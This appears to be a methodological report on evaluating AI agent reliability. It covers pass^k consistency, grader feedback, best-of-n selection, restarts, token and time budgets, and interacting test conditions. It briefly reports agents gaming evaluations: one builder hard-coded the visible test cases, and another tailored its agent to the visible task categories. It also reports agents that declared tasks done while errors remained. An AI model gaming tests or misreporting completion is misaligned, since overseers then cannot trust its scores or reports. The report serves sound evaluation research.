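*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most extensive study of consistency. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

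Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the team's summary of the results, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

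The study's results varied even with deliberate randomness turned off in the models that allow it, because small differences in how a provider's servers carry out the arithmetic can change a model's output. A company therefore can't count on a setting to make its agent repeatable.

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the observed success rate, and average the results. A task scores 1 if all trials agree and 0 if they split evenly. The two task sets in the table above both have a pass@1 of 60%, but with unlimited trials they would score 0.04 and 0.68. With only five trials, chance agreement would raise the first set's score to about 0.23 on average.

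An agent that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score. This may partly explain the study's finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, although Rabanser and colleagues attribute it to large models having more solution paths open to them. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1, so consistent failure earns no credit. This measure would give 0.36 and 0.84 for the two task sets.

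pass^k can itself be too optimistic as a forecast. As *ReliabilityBench* points out, τ-bench measures consistency without disturbing the agent's tools or rewording the requests in ways that test its robustness. An agent that succeeds eight times out of eight in those conditions may still fail when a service goes down.

### Feedback from the grader

A grader that reports its verdict while the agent is still working gives it information that a deployed agent may not have. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building or completing 20 software projects, such as a train ticket system and a BASIC interpreter. The agents submitted their code to an online judge, a server that compiles programs and runs them against a test suite. The judge returned specific verdicts, such as "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded" or "memory leak". Agents could then revise and resubmit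 their code, up to a limit of 2 to 18 submissions depending on the project.

Agents could submit each project to the same judge repeatedly. The reported score is the highest from any valid submission, and the prompt included this rule. GPT-5 in the Codex harness scored highest, with 77.9 out of 100. Tests counted for 80% of the score and a code review for 20%. A customer who receives the agent's first version would not benefit from later ones, and would have to find and report the faults.

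The judge accepted only 27.4% of all submissions, but this rate understates what the agents eventually achieved. An agent that fails three times and then passes has completed the project, though the judge accepted only a quarter of its submissions. The best-submission score ignores those three failures, so it can overstate how often agents succeed on the first attempt.

When the same tests provide feedback and decide the final score, an agent can fit its work to those tests without meeting the wider requirement. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used separate cases for feedback and final scoring. It asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Each coding agent could submit versions and receive scores and comments on two visible cases. The researchers then froze its work and tested it on six cases the coding agent had not seen.

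In 11 of the 50 runs that built an agent from scratch, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One builder had written the two visible cases directly into its code. Fitting to the visible cases explains at most part of the drop, because the unseen cases also test stated requirements that the visible ones leave out.

Another part of AgentSWE removes most of that difference. Builders had to improve an existing agent's score on one of five benchmarks, with visible and unseen tasks drawn from the same pool. The researchers kept the version that scored highest on the visible tasks, which gained 13.1 points on those tasks but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. On PinchBench, one of the five, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and wrote instructions for the categories in the visible tasks. Its agent gained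 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

Choosing the highest score inflates a result even when nobody has tuned the agent to the test. Suppose ten versions of an agent are equally good, with a true score of 50, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The highest of the ten will average nearly 58. The chosen version would average 50 on a new set of tasks.

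None of this means that feedback is useless. Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible cases for two of the AgentSWE tasks and scored every build on the same four unseen cases:

| Visible cases | PDF translation | Converting documents to slides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Two | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Four | 33.2 | 15.2 |

Each figure is the average of only three builds, and repeated builds varied widely, so the drop on the slides task with four cases could be due to chance. The gain from zero to two cases is much larger and appears on both tasks. Letting the builder practise on a few examples is realistic, since a real customer could supply them, but it is a mistake to treat the practice score as the completion rate.

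### Choosing one of several trials

Running an agent several times and keeping the best result is called best-of-n selection. If the evaluator uses the answer key to choose, the success rate is pass@n, because one success in n trials is enough. Zeng and colleagues used the grader in a similar way for their ARC-AGI-3 reruns. Companies usually have no answer key for their work, so they would have to choose with their own tests, another model or an employee, each of which is sometimes wrong.

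An imperfect selector puts a ceiling on what extra trials can achieve. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance on every task and a checker approves 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. The company runs three trials and picks at random from those the checker approves, or from all three if it approves none. For each trial:

P(correct and approved) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%

P(wrong and approved) = 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%

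An approved result is therefore correct 54/62 ≈ 87% of the time. Allowing for the cases in which the checker approves nothing, three trials give a success rate of about 83%, compared with 60% for a single trial and a pass@3 of 93.6%. With more trials, pass@k would approach 100%, but this company's success rate would never exceed 87%.

The ceiling is lower on harder tasks because a larger share of the approved results is wrong. If the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, only 53% of the results that the same checker approves are correct.

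The AgentSWE builds show that the score from repeated attempts can depend heavily on how the final build is chosen. GPT-5.6 Sol built one of the commissioned extensions three times under the same conditions, and the builds scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on unseen cases. Choosing with the answer key gives 90.5, while choosing at random gives 52.2 on average. Scores on the visible cases would not always identify the better build. For example, in another task, two of the same model's builds reached 99 on the visible cases but scored 11.0 and 6.5 on the unseen ones.

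### Restarting from a saved state

A simulator can return every object to an earlier position, which makes restarts easy to offer. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) measured how much restarts help GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots through the Codex harness. In the standard set-up, the agent observes the scene through the robot's sensors and can reset the scene only when the task allows. The study also tested two extra permissions, separately and together. One let the agent request the exact state of every object. The other raised the limit to 1,000 resets and let the agent save the simulation at any point and return to it later.

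| Set-up | Success on the same 391 tasks |
|---|---|
| Standard | 28% |
| Exact object states | 45% |
| Saved states and up to 1,000 resets | 53% |
| Both permissions | 68% |

Saved states and resets raised the success rate by 25 points, more than the 17 points from knowing exactly where everything was. Allowing both raised it by 40 points, nearly the sum of the separate gains. If we treat the standard set-up as the deployment condition, the condition effect of unlimited restarts is 25 points.

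Qin and colleagues report that 66% of the successes with saved states came after the agent had resumed from one. These successes make up about 35% of all tasks, more than the 25-point gain. The agent probably resumed from saved states on some tasks it could have completed without them, so the share of successes that involved a retry overstates how much retries helped.

Saving and restoring also lets an agent try a risky grasp, see the object fall, return to the moment before and try another. Someone using a real robot would have to put the object back by hand, and the fall might have broken it.

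Information and restarts need separate tests because simulators often offer them together. RoboARC, a set of physical puzzles described by Qin and colleagues, has a "privileged" mode that includes the simulator's code, the full state of the scene and resets. GPT-6 Astra had solved 15 of the puzzles only in that mode. In new runs on these puzzles without resets, it succeeded in 11 of 45 attempts with the standard interface and in 27 of 45 when it also knew the positions and shapes of the parts. Much of the apparent benefit of privileged access on these puzzles may therefore have come from information. The 11 successes also show that one failed run is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task.

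### What a failed attempt leaves behind

When an agent fails at a real task, it may already have sent an email, issued a refund or overwritten a record. A benchmark's reset removes all of this before the next attempt. The reset is generous because the agent avoids both the damage and the work of finding out what it has already done.

Some actions can't be repeated. In τ-bench's simulated shop, a customer can exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent has to list all the items to be exchanged before it calls the exchange tool. In one trial, GPT-4o exchanged one item first, and the customer could no longer exchange the second. A new trial restores the order, but a real customer would be left with the wrong item. Yao and colleagues excluded a method in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, because a real agent has only one chance to serve the user.

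Restarting only the conversation can leave the agent with a history that no longer matches the state of the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this mismatch in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state of the files or database, edited the history and had another model, either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, continue from there.

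The researchers' first experiment used 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They left the wrong value in place and either added a note that explained the mistake and gave the right value, or rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value. They then counted how many of the next few entries, usually including the one with the mistake, were correct at the end.

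The models got 66% of these entries right with the note, compared with 51% when the note contained no useful information. They got 44% right with the rewritten history, compared with 50% when the history was left alone. Both edits showed the model the right value. A likely reason the results differed is that the rewritten history made the entry look finished, although Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the edits also differed in other ways, including who appeared to have written the information.

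The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. The researchers varied whether a change to the database had really happened and whether the history reported it as a success or a failure. These are the shares of tasks the models went on to complete:

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |
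| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the models did better when the history was true. The bottom right cell is closest to a careless restart, in which the first attempt took effect but the agent believes nothing has changed. The completion rate there was 11 points lower than with a true history. However, a restarted agent would normally have an empty history, not a false error message.

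These experiments measure the effect of a mismatch, not how often one occurs, but mismatches did arise without any editing. In 393 of the 1,350 runs that supplied states for the first experiment, the agent declared the task done while the environment held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved.

### Where retries are part of the product

Retries are a fair test condition when results are easy to check and errors are reversible. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of a project, run the company's tests and discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. If the product itself makes three attempts and uses those tests to choose between them, its completion rate should include all three, because allowing only one would understate how often the customer gets a completed task.

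The cost of a failed attempt decides how far this argument goes. If an agent keeps trying until a reliable check approves the result, and each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then:

expected cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / p + damage per failure × (1 − p) / p

Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of success and costs $3, including the check, and the agent retries until it succeeds. If failures do no damage, a completed task costs $5 on average. If each failed attempt does $60 of damage, for example through a wrong refund, the average rises to $45, although the completion rate is the same.

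Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish between agents whose work a person reviews and agents that act alone. They note that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because someone checks the output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant when its work is reviewed, but could be unacceptable in an unattended customer-service system. Review still takes time, and it takes longer when there are more attempts to read.

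### Controls

A report should give pass@1 and pass^k from the same trials, with k chosen to suit the deployment. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in several service domains, defines both pass@k and pass^k, so readers can see what an agent can do and how reliably it does it. The number of trials must be at least k, and preferably well above it. With five trials, the estimate of pass^3 for a single task can only be 0%, 10%, 40% or 100%, so the average means little unless there are many tasks.

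If an agent may restart, the evaluator should also report how often the first attempt succeeded. *Embodied First Exam* does this when it compares harnesses. GPT-6 Astra did better in Codex than in Claude Code, and most of the difference appeared in the first episode, so restarts can't explain most of it.

Every attempt belongs in the count, including those the evaluator discards. In *Embodied Playground*, first attempts succeeded once in every 6.3 tries and second attempts once in every 12.4. A success rate for "within two attempts" doesn't show that each additional success took about twice as many tries. The report should state the average number of attempts and the total cost per completed task, including checks and any time a person spent choosing.

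The agent should not have access to the grader until its work is final, unless the deployed agent will have an equivalent check. Qin and colleagues describe a robot benchmark, RoboUniverse-Verified, that allows one attempt per task and does not let the agent ask for intermediate scores. Where practice with feedback is realistic, the evaluator can follow AgentSWE and give feedback on one set of cases, then freeze the result and score it on another set.

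In best-of-n selection, the evaluator should likewise choose between trials with the tests, model or reviewer that the company will use, and only then apply the answer key to the chosen result. Reporting pass@n alongside the resulting score shows how often the selector chose a failed trial when a successful one was available.

Finally, if state will persist between attempts in deployment, it should also persist in the test. Three versions of each task would separate the effect of a retry from that of a reset: one attempt only, a second attempt in the state the first left behind, and a second attempt after a full reset. The difference between the last two versions is the effect of the reset. In the version without a reset, the agent should receive the same record of its first attempt that it would have at work. Pakhomov and colleagues' results suggest that this record should include the mistakes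 and an accurate account of what the first attempt changed.

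## Limits on turns, tokens, time and computing power

The budget affects how many of its own mistakes an agent can correct within one trial. Evaluators set limits to keep tests affordable and comparable, but a limit can end a run that was on course to succeed. It can also allow far more money or time than a user would spend.

### What each limit cuts off

| Limit | What uses it up | Agents it affects most |
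|---|---|---|
| Turns | Each reply from the model | Those that take one small action per reply |
| Tokens | Everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning | Verbose models, and any model on a long task |
| Time | Everything that happens while the clock runs | Those with slow models or large installations |
| Money | Tokens at the provider's prices, and sometimes computing costs | Expensive models |
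| Memory, disk and processors | The programs the agent runs | Those that install large packages or run many processes at once |

Token use can grow much faster than the number of turns because many harnesses resend the whole history to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10 million tokens over 100 turns and 40 million over 200. Providers charge less for text they have already processed (cached input), so a plain token count can be a poor measure of cost. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allows each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens, weighted by type so that one output token counts as much as 20 cached input tokens.

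The limits also affect one another. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in logs from Terminal-Bench 2.0 that software installation, slow replies from the model's provider and repeated requests all used time that the agent needed for the task. Running several tasks on one machine made this worse because they shared its internet connection, which slowed every download.

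Giving an agent more of one resource can exhaust another. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the AI company Z.ai fixed a Terminal-Bench task that requires the agent to compile a large program. The container made too many processors visible to the agent, so it ran too many compilation jobs at once and ran out of memory. Z.ai reduced the number of visible processors. This change and similar repairs to the other tasks' environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

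A larger budget does not help if the agent stops early. Researchers at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, give the example of PostTrainBench in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the blog joelbkr. PostTrainBench gives agents 10 hours to improve a small language model, but several of the agents tested stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

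### Completion rate as a curve

An agent's completion rate depends on its budget, and a published score gives the rate at only one budget. METR (2026) writes this relationship as s(x), the score an agent reaches with expenditure x, where x can be money, tokens or time. A single score is enough if the curve flattens at a fairly low budget, but if the curve is still rising, the score depends on where the evaluator stopped.

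McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, show how to draw the curve without a separate experiment for every budget. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran each trial with a large token budget and recorded when it first succeeded. Then, for any smaller budget t:

completion rate at t = trials that had succeeded by t ÷ all trials

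Suppose five trials have a limit of 10 million tokens. Four succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The completion rate is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. An evaluator could correctly publish any of these figures.

To check whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested (the cap), McFadyen and colleagues calculate:

slope at the cap = (rate at the cap − rate at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

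The slope of the completion-rate curve is the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in token budget. An agent that completes 60.0% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 61.5% with 10 million has a slope of about 5. The last doubling added only 1.5 points, but if the slope holds, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens would add about 5 more. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as weak growth.

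Estimating completion rates at small budgets from a long run assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller budget. METR points out that this may be wrong if the agent knows its budget, since someone with a week for a job plans differently from someone with a day. An agent that knows it has ten minutes might skip the exploration that fills the first ten minutes of a long run, in which case the curve would understate its completion rate at ten minutes. METR doesn't know how large this effect is in practice.

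The curves in this experiment are also generous because the agent could submit up to 999 answers in a trial, and the trial counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half the trials, the agent was told whether each answer was right. In the other half, it was not told, and it could replace a correct answer with a wrong one and still get credit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those trials, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A curve used to forecast ordinary use should be based on only the answer the agent would have handed over.

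### Terminal-Bench's limits

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, task contributors set the time, memory and processor limits based on what they had used themselves. Some limits were too tight even for the known-correct solution. In the repaired version, 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits of the affected tasks to at least about 1.5 times what the correct solution and the test needed. This minimum, which they call a feasibility floor, allows a correct solution to run, but an agent also needs time to find one.

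At the default time limits of version 2.1, more than half of all failed trials were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different models, so the harness doesn't explain the whole difference. An agent that timed out might still have failed with more time. Some timed-out trials also pass, because the grader still checks whatever the agent has left behind. It passed 11.8% of the timed-out trials it checked.

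Under the original time limits, GPT-5.4 scored 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness, which is slower. Extending the limits to as much as 32 times the original closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2's slowness matters to a user who is waiting for the result but much less to one who leaves the agent running overnight.

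As the time limit increased, the completion rates of small open models, such as Qwen 3.5 27B, leveled off below those of GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.1. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures had some other cause.

Gupta and colleagues tested 13 models on version 2.0, first with the official limits and then with no limits on memory or on the agent's time. Each model attempted every task five times under each condition. These are some of the results:

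| Model | Official limits | No time or memory limits | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain as 5 to 10 points, but the 13 models' gains average 5.6 points, and six are below 5. The two weakest models gained least, probably because they could not solve the remaining tasks however long they worked. Each score has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, so the exact order of the gains means little.

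Most of the improvement came from a few tasks that agents repeatedly failed to finish in time but solved reliably without the limits. Two of these, gpt2-codegolf and torch-pipeline-parallelism, also received more memory in version 2.1, but their pass rates in Buchanan and colleagues' tests hardly changed, rising from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%. The two studies used different agents and harnesses, but the contrast suggests that the time limit held agents back more than the memory limit on these tasks, or that agents needed much more memory than the correct solution did. Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits together, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

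Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced the separate time limits with a flat eight hours for every task. Its developers first ran the tasks with a large surplus of time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Frontier models now rarely or never time out, except for Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes hit the time limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. It also exceeded its limit on output tokens, which the longer time limit did not prevent.

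The eight-hour limit makes version 4.0 better for comparing what models can do, since slow replies from a provider now rarely cause a trial to fail. It also makes the score a less reliable predictor of whether an agent can finish within an hour, because trials that take longer can now count as successes.

### When extra memory makes the task easier

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reported an experiment that separates two effects of looser limits. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of test infrastructure errors.

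The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the recommended resources. Software that runs containers takes two settings, a guaranteed allocation that it reserves for the container and a hard limit above which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The company that hosted the official leaderboard's containers let them briefly exceed the recommended amount.

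Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same harness, under six resource settings ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1×) to no cap.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1×, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | Not significant (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

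Increasing resources up to 3× prevented crashes without clearly raising the completion rate. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 percentage points, but most of the runs that no longer crashed still failed because the agent had not been on track to solve the task.

Above 3×, the success rate rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every prevented error had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the remainder to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

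In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models first install the usual Python packages for data analysis. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second approach, although both are possible under a loose one.

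On SWE-bench, Anthropic raised the memory limit to as much as five times the baseline and ran ten trials on each of 227 problems. The score rose by only 1.54 points, which fits the lighter demands of these tasks. The effect went in the same direction for several of Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models.

These results suggest comparing crash and completion rates before and after raising a limit. If the crash rate falls and the completion rate stays the same, the old limit was mainly causing infrastructure noise. If the completion rate rises by more than the crash rate falls, the extra resources have made the task easier.

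Whether the tighter or looser setting is right still depends on the deployment. If a container shuts down after a half-second spike in memory, the failure is spurious for an agent that will work on a computer that tolerates such spikes. The same crash is realistic if the agent will run on a small cloud server with an equally strict memory limit, and a test with no limit would then be generous.

### What larger token budgets reveal

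McFadyen and colleagues compared the token budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The models used tools on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), and answered questions without tools on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

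The last column below divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Approximate gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
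| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath show similar gains per tenfold increase in budget. Terminal-Bench's gain was only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by only about a third, while FrontierMath's grew tenfold. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that Terminal-Bench's typical budget leaves little room for improvement, but by the slope test described above, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The typical budget in the table is also the top of a range that starts at about 0.9 million tokens, and an evaluator at the bottom of that range would miss much more improvement. The estimates are rough, particularly for FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks in this experiment and gains that varied widely between models.

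Extra tokens help most when the agent can check its work and try something else. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related research, suggests that this explains why programming, mathematics and cybersecurity benefit and HealthBench does not. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 without it, so some of the gain depends on feedback that few users could give.

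Cybersecurity tests show the largest effects. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, reported that models solved about another 8% of the tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which used simulated company and industrial networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau.

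Small budgets distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. Tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have improved most on those tasks. AISI measures models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its short cybersecurity tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the upward trend in horizon from one model to the next was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

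AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for some purposes because, it says, the models otherwise succeed so often that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. The low limit understates what the models can do but keeps them comparable.

It is less clear how far the evidence extends beyond cybersecurity. METR researchers writing on joelbkr argue that many benchmarks give agents far smaller budgets than a person would need. For example, tasks in WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, might take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. The researchers expect recent models to do much better with budgets comparable to those wages, but did not test this. They also say METR does not yet know which tasks stop benefiting from more tokens.

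A large budget is the right choice for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do, and it may be affordable for ordinary work too. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. But for a company that will spend 50 cents on each customer enquiry, a score at 50 million tokens would be a generous estimate of the completion rate it can expect.

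### Speed and cost

Two agents with the same completion rate can differ greatly in how long they take and what they cost. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured completion rate, time and cost for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They ran every agent on the same type of virtual machine. They timed each run from when the agent received the instruction until it finished or reached a limit, which excluded preparing the machine and grading the result. If the infrastructure failed, they repeated the run.

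On 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the open model Kimi K3 matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting but took 4.4 times as long per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best score, 91.6%, in almost the same time, and cost $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71. These scores include partial credit, so they are somewhat higher than completion rates.

The best choice changed on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer and harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% at its high setting, taking about 15 minutes and costing $7.39 per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.9% at its medium setting and cost $2.91 per task. An evaluator who had tested only the easier benchmark might have concluded that paying more for Astra did not improve results.

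A token limit and a time limit can favour opposite settings of the same model. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on OSWorld with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Score | Tokens generated per task | Steps per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 1,598 | 56.0 | 492 seconds |
| Medium | 57.6% | 4,125 | 32.5 | 268 seconds |

With less reasoning, the model generated fewer tokens but repeated actions that did not work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with keyboard shortcuts. The extra steps took more time than the reasoning would have. But for Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld, moving from low to medium reasoning roughly doubled both time and cost without improving the score.

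A faster computer does not always make an agent faster. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time that GPT-6 Astra spent waiting for the machine from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but the average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Without the usual delay, screenshots arrived before the applications had finished responding. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested a second one 5.8 seconds later.

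The number of actions allowed per reply also affects how long an agent takes. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply at its highest reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6% but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. With a tight limit on time or turns, the same restriction could have lowered the score.

### Controls

An evaluator should run the agent with a generous budget, record when each trial succeeds and publish the whole curve. The completion rate on that curve at the deployment's budget is the forecast. If an agent completes 70% of tasks within the benchmark's eight hours and 45% within the 30 minutes that its users will wait, the condition effect is 25 percentage points. If the deployed agent will know its budget, running some separate trials at that budget and telling the agent about it would show whether the curve is accurate at that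 point. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle*, for example, can check their remaining time and tokens at any point.

The report should also state how many trials ended at each limit, because a failure at the time limit needs a different fix from a wrong answer. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records why each run ended and includes failed runs in its figures for time and tokens. Leaving them out would understate how much of both an agent uses, since a failing agent often uses its whole budget. The paper compares times only between runs on the same hardware.

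AISI and Irregular recommend reporting the cost per success (the total cost of all trials divided by the number of successes) at several budgets. This figure often falls at first and then rises. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials with each of three spending limits, and every failed trial spends the full amount:

| Limit per trial | Completion rate | Average cost per trial | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
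| $1 | 5% | $1.00 | $20.00 |
| $4 | 40% | $3.00 | $7.50 |
| $16 | 50% | $9.50 | $19.00 |

The $1 limit ends most runs too early, and the $16 limit mainly prolongs runs that will fail anyway. Raising the limit from $4 to $16 adds ten successes for another $650, or $65 per additional success, which the averages don't show. That may be worth paying for a difficult security audit but not for sorting email.

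Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed allocation and a separate hard ceiling for each task's memory and processors. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in use, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels do not differ by more than chance. A ceiling of three times the recommended resources achieved this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other benchmarks need their own calibration. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points until evaluators publish these settings.

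The evaluator can test sensitivity by doubling one limit at a time and rerunning a sample of tasks, then doubling all the limits together. The last run matters because extra time doesn't help an agent that has already run out of tokens, and vice versa. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because providers respond more slowly when they are busy, although it has not measured the effect. Spreading the runs over several days and times of day reduces the risk of attributing a provider's slowdown to the model.

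Scores from before and after a change in limits do not belong in the same ranking. Terminal-Bench now gets a new major version number whenever the agent's resources change, so users know they need to rerun the trials. If only the grader changes, they just need to regrade the old runs.

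## How the conditions combine in messy tasks and real work

A deployed agent usually loses several of the advantages it had in a benchmark at once. A company that opens its whole document store to an agent may also send it vague requests, cut it off after ten minutes and point it at a website that often breaks. Most matched comparisons change one condition at a time, and adding up their results can greatly underestimate or overestimate the combined effect.

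### Why separate losses do not add up

Suppose an agent can finish a report in 15 turns if it has the right file, and in 23 if it has to search for the file first. With a limit of 40 turns, it finishes either way. With a limit of 20, it still finishes if it has the file. But if the evaluator withholds the file and also cuts the limit to 20, the agent runs out of turns and fails.

Losses from different conditions can also overlap. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks under benchmark conditions. Vague instructions alone would make it fail 20 of those 80, and a faulty website alone would make it fail 16. If 10 tasks are in both groups, the two problems together cause 26 more failures, not 36, because the faulty website adds no failures on the 10 tasks where the agent has already misunderstood the request.

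The interaction between two conditions is the error that comes from adding:

interaction = loss from both changes together − (loss from one alone + loss from the other alone)

In the second example, the interaction is −10 points. If each problem independently removed a fixed share of the successes, it would be −4 points. Vague instructions would leave 75% of the successes and the faulty website 80%, so the completion rate would be 80% × 0.75 × 0.80 = 48%. That is a loss of 32 points, 4 fewer than the sum of the separate losses (20 + 16). Adding separate losses becomes less accurate as the number of conditions grows. Five independent problems that each remove a fifth of the successes leave about a third of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), but adding the five losses would give a completion rate of zero.

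Two experiments measured how conditions combine. For the simulated robots in *Embodied First Exam*, the sum of the separate gains from exact object positions and saved states was close to the gain from both together. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget helped nearly twice as much when the model was told whether each answer was right. There is no general rule for how much one condition changes the effect of another, so an evaluator has to measure it, for example with a factorial design, which tests every combination of the conditions.

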